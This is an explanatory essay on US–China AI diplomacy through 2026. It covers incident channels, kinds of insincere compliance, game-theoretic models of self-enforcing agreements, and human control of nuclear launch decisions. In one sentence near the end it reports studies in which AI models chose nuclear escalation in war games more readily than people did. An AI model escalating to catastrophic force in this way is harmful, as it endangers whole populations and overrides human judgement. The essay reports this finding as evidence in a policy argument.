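# US–China AI agreements that keep their value if one side cheats

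## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what insincere compliance means

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since 2024 their governments have met several times to discuss the dangers. These meetings have produced only a few short statements. The governments have affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and have agreed to keep talking and to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Outside experts have proposed much more, including limits on AI development itself.

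Either government may well cheat on an AI agreement, which is the usual objection to making one. Some agreements would leave the honest government no worse off even if its partner signed with no intention of complying, while others would leave it badly exposed. Telling them apart requires knowing what the two governments have agreed and what insincere compliance would look like.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

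American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Joe Biden was president. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

By the time Donald Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, AI models had become much better at finding security flaws in software. Just before the trip, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese models would soon match American ones at this and pose comparable risks. In Beijing, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

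The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was also their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, though not their first ever. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of a serious AI failure or misuse. They also scheduled another exchange for November.

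Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called there for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to the Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua (杨 and 王, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Xinhua report does not mention this agreement.

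### One agreement, two texts

The September agreement is the most concrete of these, and it exists in two versions. The White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government published a list of eight points, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives in full. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two passages on AI one after the other. Each is three sentences long, and although they are not identical, they are close enough that the two sides must have negotiated them together.

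| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Scope of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to rename the technology | yes, by both leaders | not mentioned |

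The oddest difference is over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list doesn't mention this, though it does include sending two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Two months later, Xinhua's report from Shenzhen still had Xi talking about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence.

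For now, the choice of term is mostly a matter of taste. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so "SI" in American documents now means AI in general. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could one day point to the American wording and argue that no "super intelligence" incident had occurred. The argument would be weak, but weak arguments are often enough when no court will hear the dispute.

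The difference between "by" and "in" November matters even less, although an October meeting would have satisfied only the text that says "by". The omissions in both texts matter much more. Neither defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would then have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement names who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

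The two governments had produced mismatched accounts before. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared their reports of the May summit and found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which seems right. The usefulness is part of the problem, because the vague wording that lets rivals agree at all also lets either one abandon the substance later without breaking the agreement.

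### The exchange due in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's 10 November remarks on what the American side hoped for from the November exchange. He hoped the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings.

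Chinese state media, and possibly the Chinese government, had their own list of issues to settle. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-run commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) talked to people close to the negotiations. A person involved in the talks on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September, so the specifics would have to wait for November. These included a shared definition of a "major risk" and rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, and with what information. The commentary also called for consequences if a government failed to report, and warned that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

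Whether any of this happened is unclear. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention a separate AI session. On 24 November Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still referred to the exchange only as set for November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen. Bessent was there, and 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) had reported in September that he expected senior officials to discuss AI risks and the channel in that city. If they did meet, neither government appears to have published any results. There is no public definition of an incident and no named office at either end of the channel.

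As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to have a channel and a dialogue, and have made brief statements about human control. The two presidents may meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What sort of promise this is

A *treaty* binds a state under international law. Governments usually need some domestic approval before they can join one. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, though presidents also make binding agreements by other routes. A *political commitment* is a promise between governments that they understand to have no legal force. A government that breaks one loses goodwill and reputation, but the other side has no legal claim against it.

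*Matching statements* are looser still. Each government publishes its own account of what it accepts, and the two accounts more or less agree, but there is no common document to consult where they differ. The September texts record a political commitment in this form, but anyone who wants to hold a government to it has to choose which version to quote.

Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at Carnegie, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and that the two countries should pursue what he calls AI safety in parallel rather than work toward a treaty. Under this approach, each government reduces the risks of its own systems because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides use talks to pass on warnings and testing methods, and to get some idea of what the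 other is doing.

Sheehan says explicitly that none of this depends on trust. The Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a danger seriously, but a long technical conversation tends to make it obvious whether those officials have thought hard about it. This is a sensible point, though Sheehan partly concedes that understanding a danger doesn't guarantee acting on it. A government can understand a risk well and still decide to run it in secret.

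### Four ways of not meaning it

*Defection* means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret. *Insincere compliance* means signing or affirming an agreement while intending to ignore it, evade it or keep only its letter. The two can overlap, but either can occur without the other. A government might sign in good faith and defect five years later under a new leader, or sign in bad faith and never violate the agreement because it requires so little. *Verification* means checking whether the other side is complying without relying on its word, using methods such as satellite photographs, inspections and intelligence. It can detect forbidden conduct but not intentions, so it can't detect insincere compliance that involves no forbidden conduct.

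When people think of insincere compliance, they usually have secret cheating in mind. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then ran a large secret programme to make them. Such cheating harms the honest side, which keeps complying and bears the full disadvantage of its restraint for as long as the cheating stays secret. With a promise to report AI incidents, secret cheating would mean that a laboratory loses control of a model and its government finds out but doesn't tell the other government.

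A government can follow only the letter of an agreement without hiding anything. The September texts provide for the two sides to "exchange views", and officials can do that by reading prepared remarks to each other. A government also complies if it never judges any of its own accidents to be an "incident". An inspector could attend every meeting and find no violation. Careful drafting does more than verification to prevent this kind of evasion, which is why the missing definitions matter.

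Stalling is harder to recognise, because it looks like ordinary bureaucracy. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", in the words of the Chinese text, which sets no deadline. If a government has not named an officer to answer the AI line after six months, it might be acting in bad faith, or two of its ministries might be fighting over who gets the job. A government that stalls on purpose can benefit if its partner holds back sanctions or other measures to avoid spoiling the talks. Sheehan has a related worry that Beijing might offer safety measures in exchange for looser American controls on chip exports. If that is all Chinese officials want, he writes, the United States should walk away.

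A government can also comply insincerely by keeping to an agreement, perhaps for years, then openly leaving when it suits, after the other side has adapted. By then the honest side may have closed a programme, lost its specialists or built its plans around the agreement, while the government that always meant to leave has prepared for its exit. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had also cheated in secret before it left, so one government can combine different kinds of insincere compliance. Leaving is not insincere in itself. The United States gave the required six months' notice when it quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and there is little reason to think Richard Nixon signed the treaty in 1972 intending the country to leave it.

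Chinese officials have grounds to ask whether the United States would comply sincerely, though Americans tend to discuss insincere compliance as a question about China. The Straits Times recalled that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, responded to the new dialogue by warning that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither remark proves bad faith, but a cautious reader in Beijing would take note of both.

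Officials who negotiate an incident channel may be sincere while the agency that would have to report the incident has no intention of doing so. To the other country, this looks the same as insincerity by the whole government and has the same effect. It is therefore safer to judge an agreement by what the honest side would have left if the other government never meant to comply than by trying to work out who is sincere.

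## How to tell whether an agreement needs trust

A government weighing an agreement with a rival has to estimate three things: the chance that the rival complies (p), its own gain if both sides comply (Bc), and its own gain if it complies but the rival cheats (Bd). Both gains are relative to having no agreement, and Bd is often negative.

The baseline is what would have happened without the agreement, which is easy to confuse with what would have happened if both sides had kept it. Suppose two countries ban a weapon and one secretly builds it, as it would have done without the ban. The honest country is much worse off than if both had kept the ban, but the ban caused only the harm that came from what the honest country did differently because of it, such as cancelling its own weapon or neglecting its defences. If that country changed nothing that mattered, Bd is about zero, however badly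 the rival behaves.

### The break-even chance

On average, the agreement is worth this much to the honest side:

p × Bc + (1 − p) × Bd

If neither Bc nor Bd is negative, the total can't be negative either, and the government can sign without any trust. (Bc can be negative, because some agreements do harm even when nobody cheats, but assume for now that it is positive.) If Bd is negative, the government should sign when the total is at least zero, which rearranges to:

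p ≥ −Bd / (Bc − Bd)

In an agreement with Bc = 10 and Bd = −1, the honest side might lose only some staff time if its rival cheats. The break-even chance of compliance is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a government could see a 90% chance of cheating and still expect to benefit from signing. If Bd is instead −40, perhaps because the honest side has to scrap something that its rival secretly keeps, the break-even chance rises to 40/50, or 0.8. The benefit of joint compliance is the same in both cases, but the second agreement makes sense only for a government that is fairly sure its partner will comply.

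The break-even chance depends only on the ratio of Bc to Bd. In the second case, doubling the benefit or halving the loss lowers it to 0.67. Negotiators probably have more control over the loss, since they can ask less of each side at the start or make the agreement easy to leave.

The test also applies outside diplomacy. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman treats trusting someone as a bet, worth placing when p/(1 − p) is greater than the potential loss divided by the potential gain, which is the same condition written as odds. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner called a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, because a shipyard in Amsterdam wouldn't release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract. The bank stood to gain the shipowner's future business. If that was worth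 £10,000, the manager had to be about 95 percent sure of getting the money back.

The Hambros banker could be that sure because knowing his customers was his job. Coleman observes that p, the chance that the other side keeps its word, is often the hardest of the three quantities to know, and this is surely true between Washington and Beijing. An agreement with a break-even chance of 0.09 is attractive partly because a rough estimate of p is good enough. If the break-even chance is 0.8, the government needs to know its rival about as well as Hambros knew Norwegian shipowners.

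The formula assumes a government that is indifferent to risk, but a loss from which a country could not recover deserves more weight than an average gives it. It also treats p as fixed, when p depends on the terms. Terms that badly hurt an honest side when the other cheats often reward the cheat as well, so p tends to be low in the cases where it needs to be high. The other government also makes its own calculation, using its own estimates. If an agreement is safe for Washington and dangerous for Beijing, Chinese officials will either refuse it or sign it without meaning to comply.

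A small Bd can also make a government more trustworthy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) argued that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, instead of cheating first out of fear. He gave the example of Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. But Jervis also warned that a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can use that safety to exploit them.

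### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court can enforce an agreement between the two governments, so it has to rest on self-interest. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser 1980) studies agreements of this kind, in which each party decides for itself whether to continue and stops only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) explains that the injured party's only remedy, once it discovers a violation, is to end the agreement. No outsider decides whether a violation occurred, whether it was deliberate or what damages the violator owes. Telser was writing about buyers and sellers, but the description fits the United States and China at least as well.

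Each side may keep an agreement out of self-interest for several reasons. It may already want to do what the agreement requires. A government that tests its own models for dangerous flaws, because its citizens would be among the first victims, will keep testing whether or not its rival does. Sheehan's proposal for AI safety in parallel relies on motives like this. In other cases, both sides need to follow the same convention and care little which one. Sometimes each side would like to cheat but doesn't because the other would find out and retaliate.

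Game theorists describe such situations with tables of payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the United States and the second is China's. Higher numbers are better. The simplest case is a *coordination game*, in which both sides only need to match:

| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

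Once each government expects the other to use format A, neither gains by switching, even if it signed the agreement intending to cheat. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives air traffic guidelines as an example of an agreement that largely enforces itself, but he thinks there are very few others.

A *trust dilemma* is less comfortable:

| | China complies | China cheats |
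|---|---|---|
| **US complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US cheats** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them could run off after a rabbit. Both sides do best when both comply, so a government will comply if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to cheat, it will cheat too, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. The agreement can therefore fail even if neither government is greedy, as long as each suspects that the other fears being cheated.

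In a *prisoner's dilemma*, greed is enough:

| | China complies | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by cheating (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for China. Both therefore end up with 1, though both would prefer 3. Officials who think this way can overlook the outcome they would prefer. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border, in which the army compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but never mentioned that neither might build.

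If joint cheating stands for having no agreement, the break-even chance is the same in the trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, Bc is 2 and Bd is −1, so the honest side needs p to be at least one third. The games differ in whether the rival gains by cheating an honest partner. In the trust dilemma, it gets 3 instead of 4, so p may well be high. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 instead of 3, so a rational rival will cheat if the game is played only once. A government therefore has to consider both what it stands to lose if its rival cheats and whether the rival would gain by cheating.

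A government that has signed an agreement in a trust dilemma can still cheat. With the payoffs above, it does better to comply only if p is at least one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, points out that this threshold falls as joint compliance becomes more valuable compared with joint cheating. If joint compliance were worth 10 to each side instead of 4, the threshold would drop to one eighth.

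Choosing the right payoff table is harder than solving it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI scenarios based on game theory, matches standard-setting to coordination, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Fearon is sceptical of the whole exercise because, he says, most of the work goes into arguing about what the governments really prefer, and the theory doesn't help with that. His complaint is fair, and it also applies to estimates of Bc and Bd. These estimates don't settle the argument, but readers can use them to see which disagreement matters.

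### How long cheating stays hidden

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier when the same governments face it repeatedly, because a government that cheats today can be punished later. Whether the threat of punishment deters cheating depends heavily on how long the cheating would stay hidden.

T is the payoff from cheating an honest partner (5 in the table), R is the payoff from joint compliance (3) and P is the payoff from joint cheating (1). The *discount factor*, δ, is how much a government values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Suppose each side complies until it discovers cheating and then cheats forever, a strategy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. Suppose also that a cheat gets T for k periods before the other side discovers the cheating and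 responds.

A government that always complies gets R in every period, which has a present value of:

R / (1 − δ)

A government that cheats gets T for k periods and P in every period after that:

[T × (1 − δᵏ) + P × δᵏ] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T × (1 − δᵏ) + P × δᵏ. Collecting the terms in δᵏ gives:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. This means a government will keep to the agreement only if it cares at least half as much about what happens after discovery as about what happens today. The longer discovery takes, the more patient the government has to be. If discovery takes one period, a discount factor (δ) of 0.5 is enough. If it takes four, δ has to be at least the fourth root of 0.5, which is about 0.84. At twelve periods, it has to be at least about 0.94.

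A larger payoff from cheating also makes the condition harder to meet. If the payoff from cheating an honest partner were 20 instead of 5, a government would need a discount factor of about 0.89 even with a lag of one period, and about 0.97 with a lag of four.

Fearon derived the same condition in continuous time, with e^(−rΔ) in place of δᵏ, where r is the discount rate and Δ is the time needed to respond to cheating as well as detect it. An intelligence agency might spot a violation within a week, but if its government then argues about the evidence for a year, the other side can keep cheating unanswered for that year. If governments could detect and answer cheating instantly, nobody could profit from it and there would be no enforcement problem. Fearon also found that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by breaking them.

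Delay also hurts the honest side directly. With the payoffs above, that side loses 1 for each period it complies alone, so it loses about 4 over a four-period lag. Better detection therefore makes cheating less attractive, and less harmful if it still happens.

All of this assumes that the honest side can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. Fearon warns that the threat of retaliation can fail when events shift the balance of power, because the victim may later be too weak to respond effectively. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that the time available to respond may also shrink while an AI agreement is in force, because growing computing power lets a secret programme catch up sooner.

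Repetition does not guarantee cooperation either. Rasmusen (1999), reviewing a book on self-enforcing agreements, notes that under the "Folk Theorem" of game theory, indefinitely repeated games of this kind have infinitely many equilibria, including one in which both sides cheat forever. Two patient governments with excellent intelligence could still keep cheating because neither has a reason to expect the other to stop.

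### Agreeing on terms before keeping them

Even when an agreement could enforce itself, the two sides must first settle on its terms. Fearon's main complaint about earlier work on cooperation was that it assumed each issue posed either the problem of choosing a deal or the problem of keeping it. In his view, governments usually face both, in that order. There are almost always many possible deals that both sides would prefer to none, and the two sides rank them differently. In his model, two governments must choose between two deals. Each holds out for the one it prefers, even though delay hurts it, until one gives in. They face the repeated prisoner's dilemma of keeping the deal only after that.

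The more the governments value the future, the easier it is for them to keep a deal, but the harder it is for them to reach one, because each has more reason to hold out for terms that will benefit it for longer. Fearon thinks this explains much of the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Monitoring was difficult at the time, but Dulles also had reason to delay because he expected better terms later.

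In Fearon's model, if neither side expects any deal to hold, the terms stop mattering, and a government may as well concede whatever the other side wants without intending to comply. Fearon therefore expects governments in this position to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not bargain at all. Hard bargaining over details is a mildly encouraging sign, because it suggests that the parties expect the details to bind them.

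The September texts on AI don't define what counts as an incident, so they look rather like the vague agreements in this list. But Fearon allows that a vague framework can also structure later talks. The Chinese commentary asked for reporting deadlines and for consequences if a government failed to report. This suggests that at least a few people in Beijing expected the details to matter, but the evidence is weak because it is easy to ask for strict terms in public.

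### Do easily kept agreements change anything?

An agreement may need no trust because it requires nothing of its parties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the best-known version of this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that lapses come mainly from unclear wording, limited capacity or events that governments can't control. These scholars recommended settling disputes, helping states that struggle to comply and making everyone's conduct more visible, rather than punishing violations.

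Downs and colleagues accepted that governments rarely violate their treaties, but disagreed about what this shows. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't realize that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so a low rate of violations may only show that they avoid the difficult ones.

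Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer larger rewards for cheating, so they need heavier punishment to deter it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and have a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even endless punishment cannot protect a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

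The historical evidence is uneven but hard to dismiss. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing level and allowed more missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more than most arms agreements, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan did so systematically, and even the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit.

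An agreement that changes nothing passes the test because its Bd is zero, but it is worthless because its Bc is also zero. A government should therefore look at the size of Bc as well as the break-even chance, and be suspicious of an agreement that is safe only because it changes nothing.

Fearon accepted that governments avoid deals they can't enforce, but he doubted that this was why arms control stayed shallow. If leaders had been giving up large benefits because they couldn't enforce deals, they should have been unhappy about it and looking for a solution. Downs and colleagues didn't show that leaders felt or acted this way. The Dulles memo suggests that some were content to wait.

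Downs and colleagues conceded that some later arms agreements, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, though they thought the collapse of the Soviet system made these agreements hard to interpret. They also wrote that new technology, changing prices, domestic change and new ideas had done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan consider whether outside coercion can even crowd out the willingness to cooperate that would otherwise hold an agreement together.

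An agreement can also be easy to keep and still change what states do. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years arguing about a ban on all nuclear tests, and were stuck on how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fearon calls the treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing", because either side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere and could then do the same. Testing continued underground, so the treaty restricted less than many people had hoped. But both countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, which they had done on a huge scale the year before.

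Rule-makers can sometimes get more depth by changing what they regulate. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and discharges ran from about three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the sanctions, while the managerial school credits the visibility. Both are probably right, because the sanctions would have been of little use without something inspectors could see.

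Two governments that would act the same way without an agreement may not know this about each other. In a trust dilemma, that uncertainty can be enough to make both cheat, and an agreement can prevent this by giving each a reason to expect the other to comply. Written rules also help define what counts as cheating, a point Fearon takes from earlier work on international institutions. Without them, one government may see an ordinary act as a betrayal, or be unable to persuade anyone else that a real betrayal took place. Regular meetings can also make it easier to negotiate a more ambitious agreement later.

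Finally, the claim that a government "would have done it anyway" applies only to the government in power. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, and that even a state content with the status quo may later change its mind. A written promise can't prevent that. But if the agreement says clearly what both sides will do, a new leader who wants to stop has to break a promise or openly withdraw from it, rather than simply let the practice lapse.

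## Human control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Of the two governments' agreements on AI, this one comes closest to requiring no trust. American officials took about three years to reach it, and some of the versions they wrote during that time promise much more.

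### How the sentence came about

The idea entered American policy through an advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, McGuire recalled suggesting in mid-2021 that the government should rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire thinks a version of it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear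 policy, almost because the officials had bigger things to argue about.

In August 2022, two months before that review came out, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, adds that the State Department put the same wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

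Vaddi recalls that American officials spent a couple of years trying to get a similar statement from China. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed the three-power wording at a military AI summit in Seoul. China did not sign, and the White House had already disclosed that Beijing was refusing to make such a commitment, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

Two months later Xi accepted the much shorter Lima sentence. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Vaddi considers getting "the same sentence on two readouts" (the summaries each government publishes after a meeting) a win, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. We can only guess why Xi accepted this sentence after refusing the other. Perhaps it was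 because the Lima wording covers less, and because he could affirm it as Washington's equal instead of joining 60 other countries in a process that Western governments led.

Congress put its own version into Section 1638 of the annual defense act, which Biden signed that December. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes how the advocacy group worked with committee staff on the provision.

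China's language has since wavered. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, read this as a return to broader wording. But in April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the Lima sentence in its report to the next treaty conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), so China has not disowned the sentence. Nine days later the ministry published its proposals for the conference's final document, *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), which include nothing on AI and stress that no risk reduction measures are "universally applicable". China seems content to share the sentence with the United States but less keen for it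 to become a rule for everyone.

The Trump administration restated the American promise in its own report to the conference in May 2026. Bessent later extended the idea to military decisions in general in his account of the Shenzhen meeting.

### Which steps the texts cover

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a government uses to warn its nuclear forces and give them orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. In an attack, the process can be simplified to roughly six steps.

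Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles in flight (sensing). Duty officers and computers judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they will land (assessment). Senior commanders brief the leader and set out the options (advice). The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons and how (decision). A coded order goes to the forces, who check that it is genuine (transmission). Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft then carry it out (execution). If the leader wants to launch before the incoming missiles land, all of this has to happen within minutes. In other crises, leaders may have days or weeks.

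In the United States, only the president can authorise a launch. In China, the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. According to one study that Saalman cites, the commission's orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the usual terms for degrees of automation, which come from the Pentagon's rules for weapons. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot attack until an operator has selected and authorised the target. A person *on the loop* can stop the system, but it does not wait for permission. In a *fully automated* system, nobody can authorise the target or stop the system. These definitions suit execution well but are harder to apply to sensing, because nobody approves each radar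 return.

The texts differ a great deal in how many of the six steps they reach:

| Text | Sensing, assessment and advice | Decision | Transmission | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2021 | Not covered | Human | Not covered | Not covered |
| US–UK–French paper, 2022, and Seoul text, 2024 | Human, where "critical" | Human, by implication | Human, where "critical" | Human, where "critical" |
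| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human, where "critical" | President | Human, where "critical" | Human, where "critical" |
| Biden–Xi sentence, 2024, repeated by China in 2026 | Not covered | Human | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | AI welcome, with care | President | AI must not compromise the checking of orders | "Positive human actions" |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Human, for "relevant" weapons |
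| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Human, for "informing" | President | Human, for "executing" | Human, for "executing" |

The word "informing" matters most in the American texts because it extends the commitment from the president's decision back to the warning centre. How far back it extends is unclear, since no government has published a list of which actions are critical. The 2026 report omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which may reflect a change of policy or only an edit for length.

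In Section 1638, Congress welcomes AI in early warning and planning but declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, or the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. Vaddi reads this principle as going further than the other texts. He argues that if a president delegated decisions to a regional commander, that commander would have to be in the loop too. This matters more if the Pentagon goes ahead with plans to give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role, which the Arms Control Association (2026) described in August.

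The Lima sentence covers one of six steps. McGuire would defend that narrow scope. People sometimes misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he calls "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning. Faster and more accurate detection could give a president more time to think.

### What it costs to keep the decision human

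McGuire argues that the United States gives up very little by leaving the first decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. The decision puts one person under great stress for a few minutes, but the system is designed for that and has backups in case a decapitation strike kills the leadership. He argues that removing the human would add a large risk for minimal benefit. He also mentions recent studies in which AI models resorted to nuclear weapons in war games more readily than people do, though he accepts that better models might behave differently.

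One objection is that Russia has automated part of this process, so automation must have some advantage. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, in the 1980s so that it could retaliate after a decapitation strike. In most published accounts, leaders switch it on in a crisis. If the system then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the high command, authority passes to a small crew in a bunker, who can launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire.

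McGuire says Russia has Perimeter because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order, and because its military is less professional than America's. American commanders expect their crews to obey, so they have much less use for an automatic chain of command. He adds that no one in Moscow thinks of having the system as winning a race. If the bunker crew exists, Perimeter may not break a promise of human control, since people still make the final decision.

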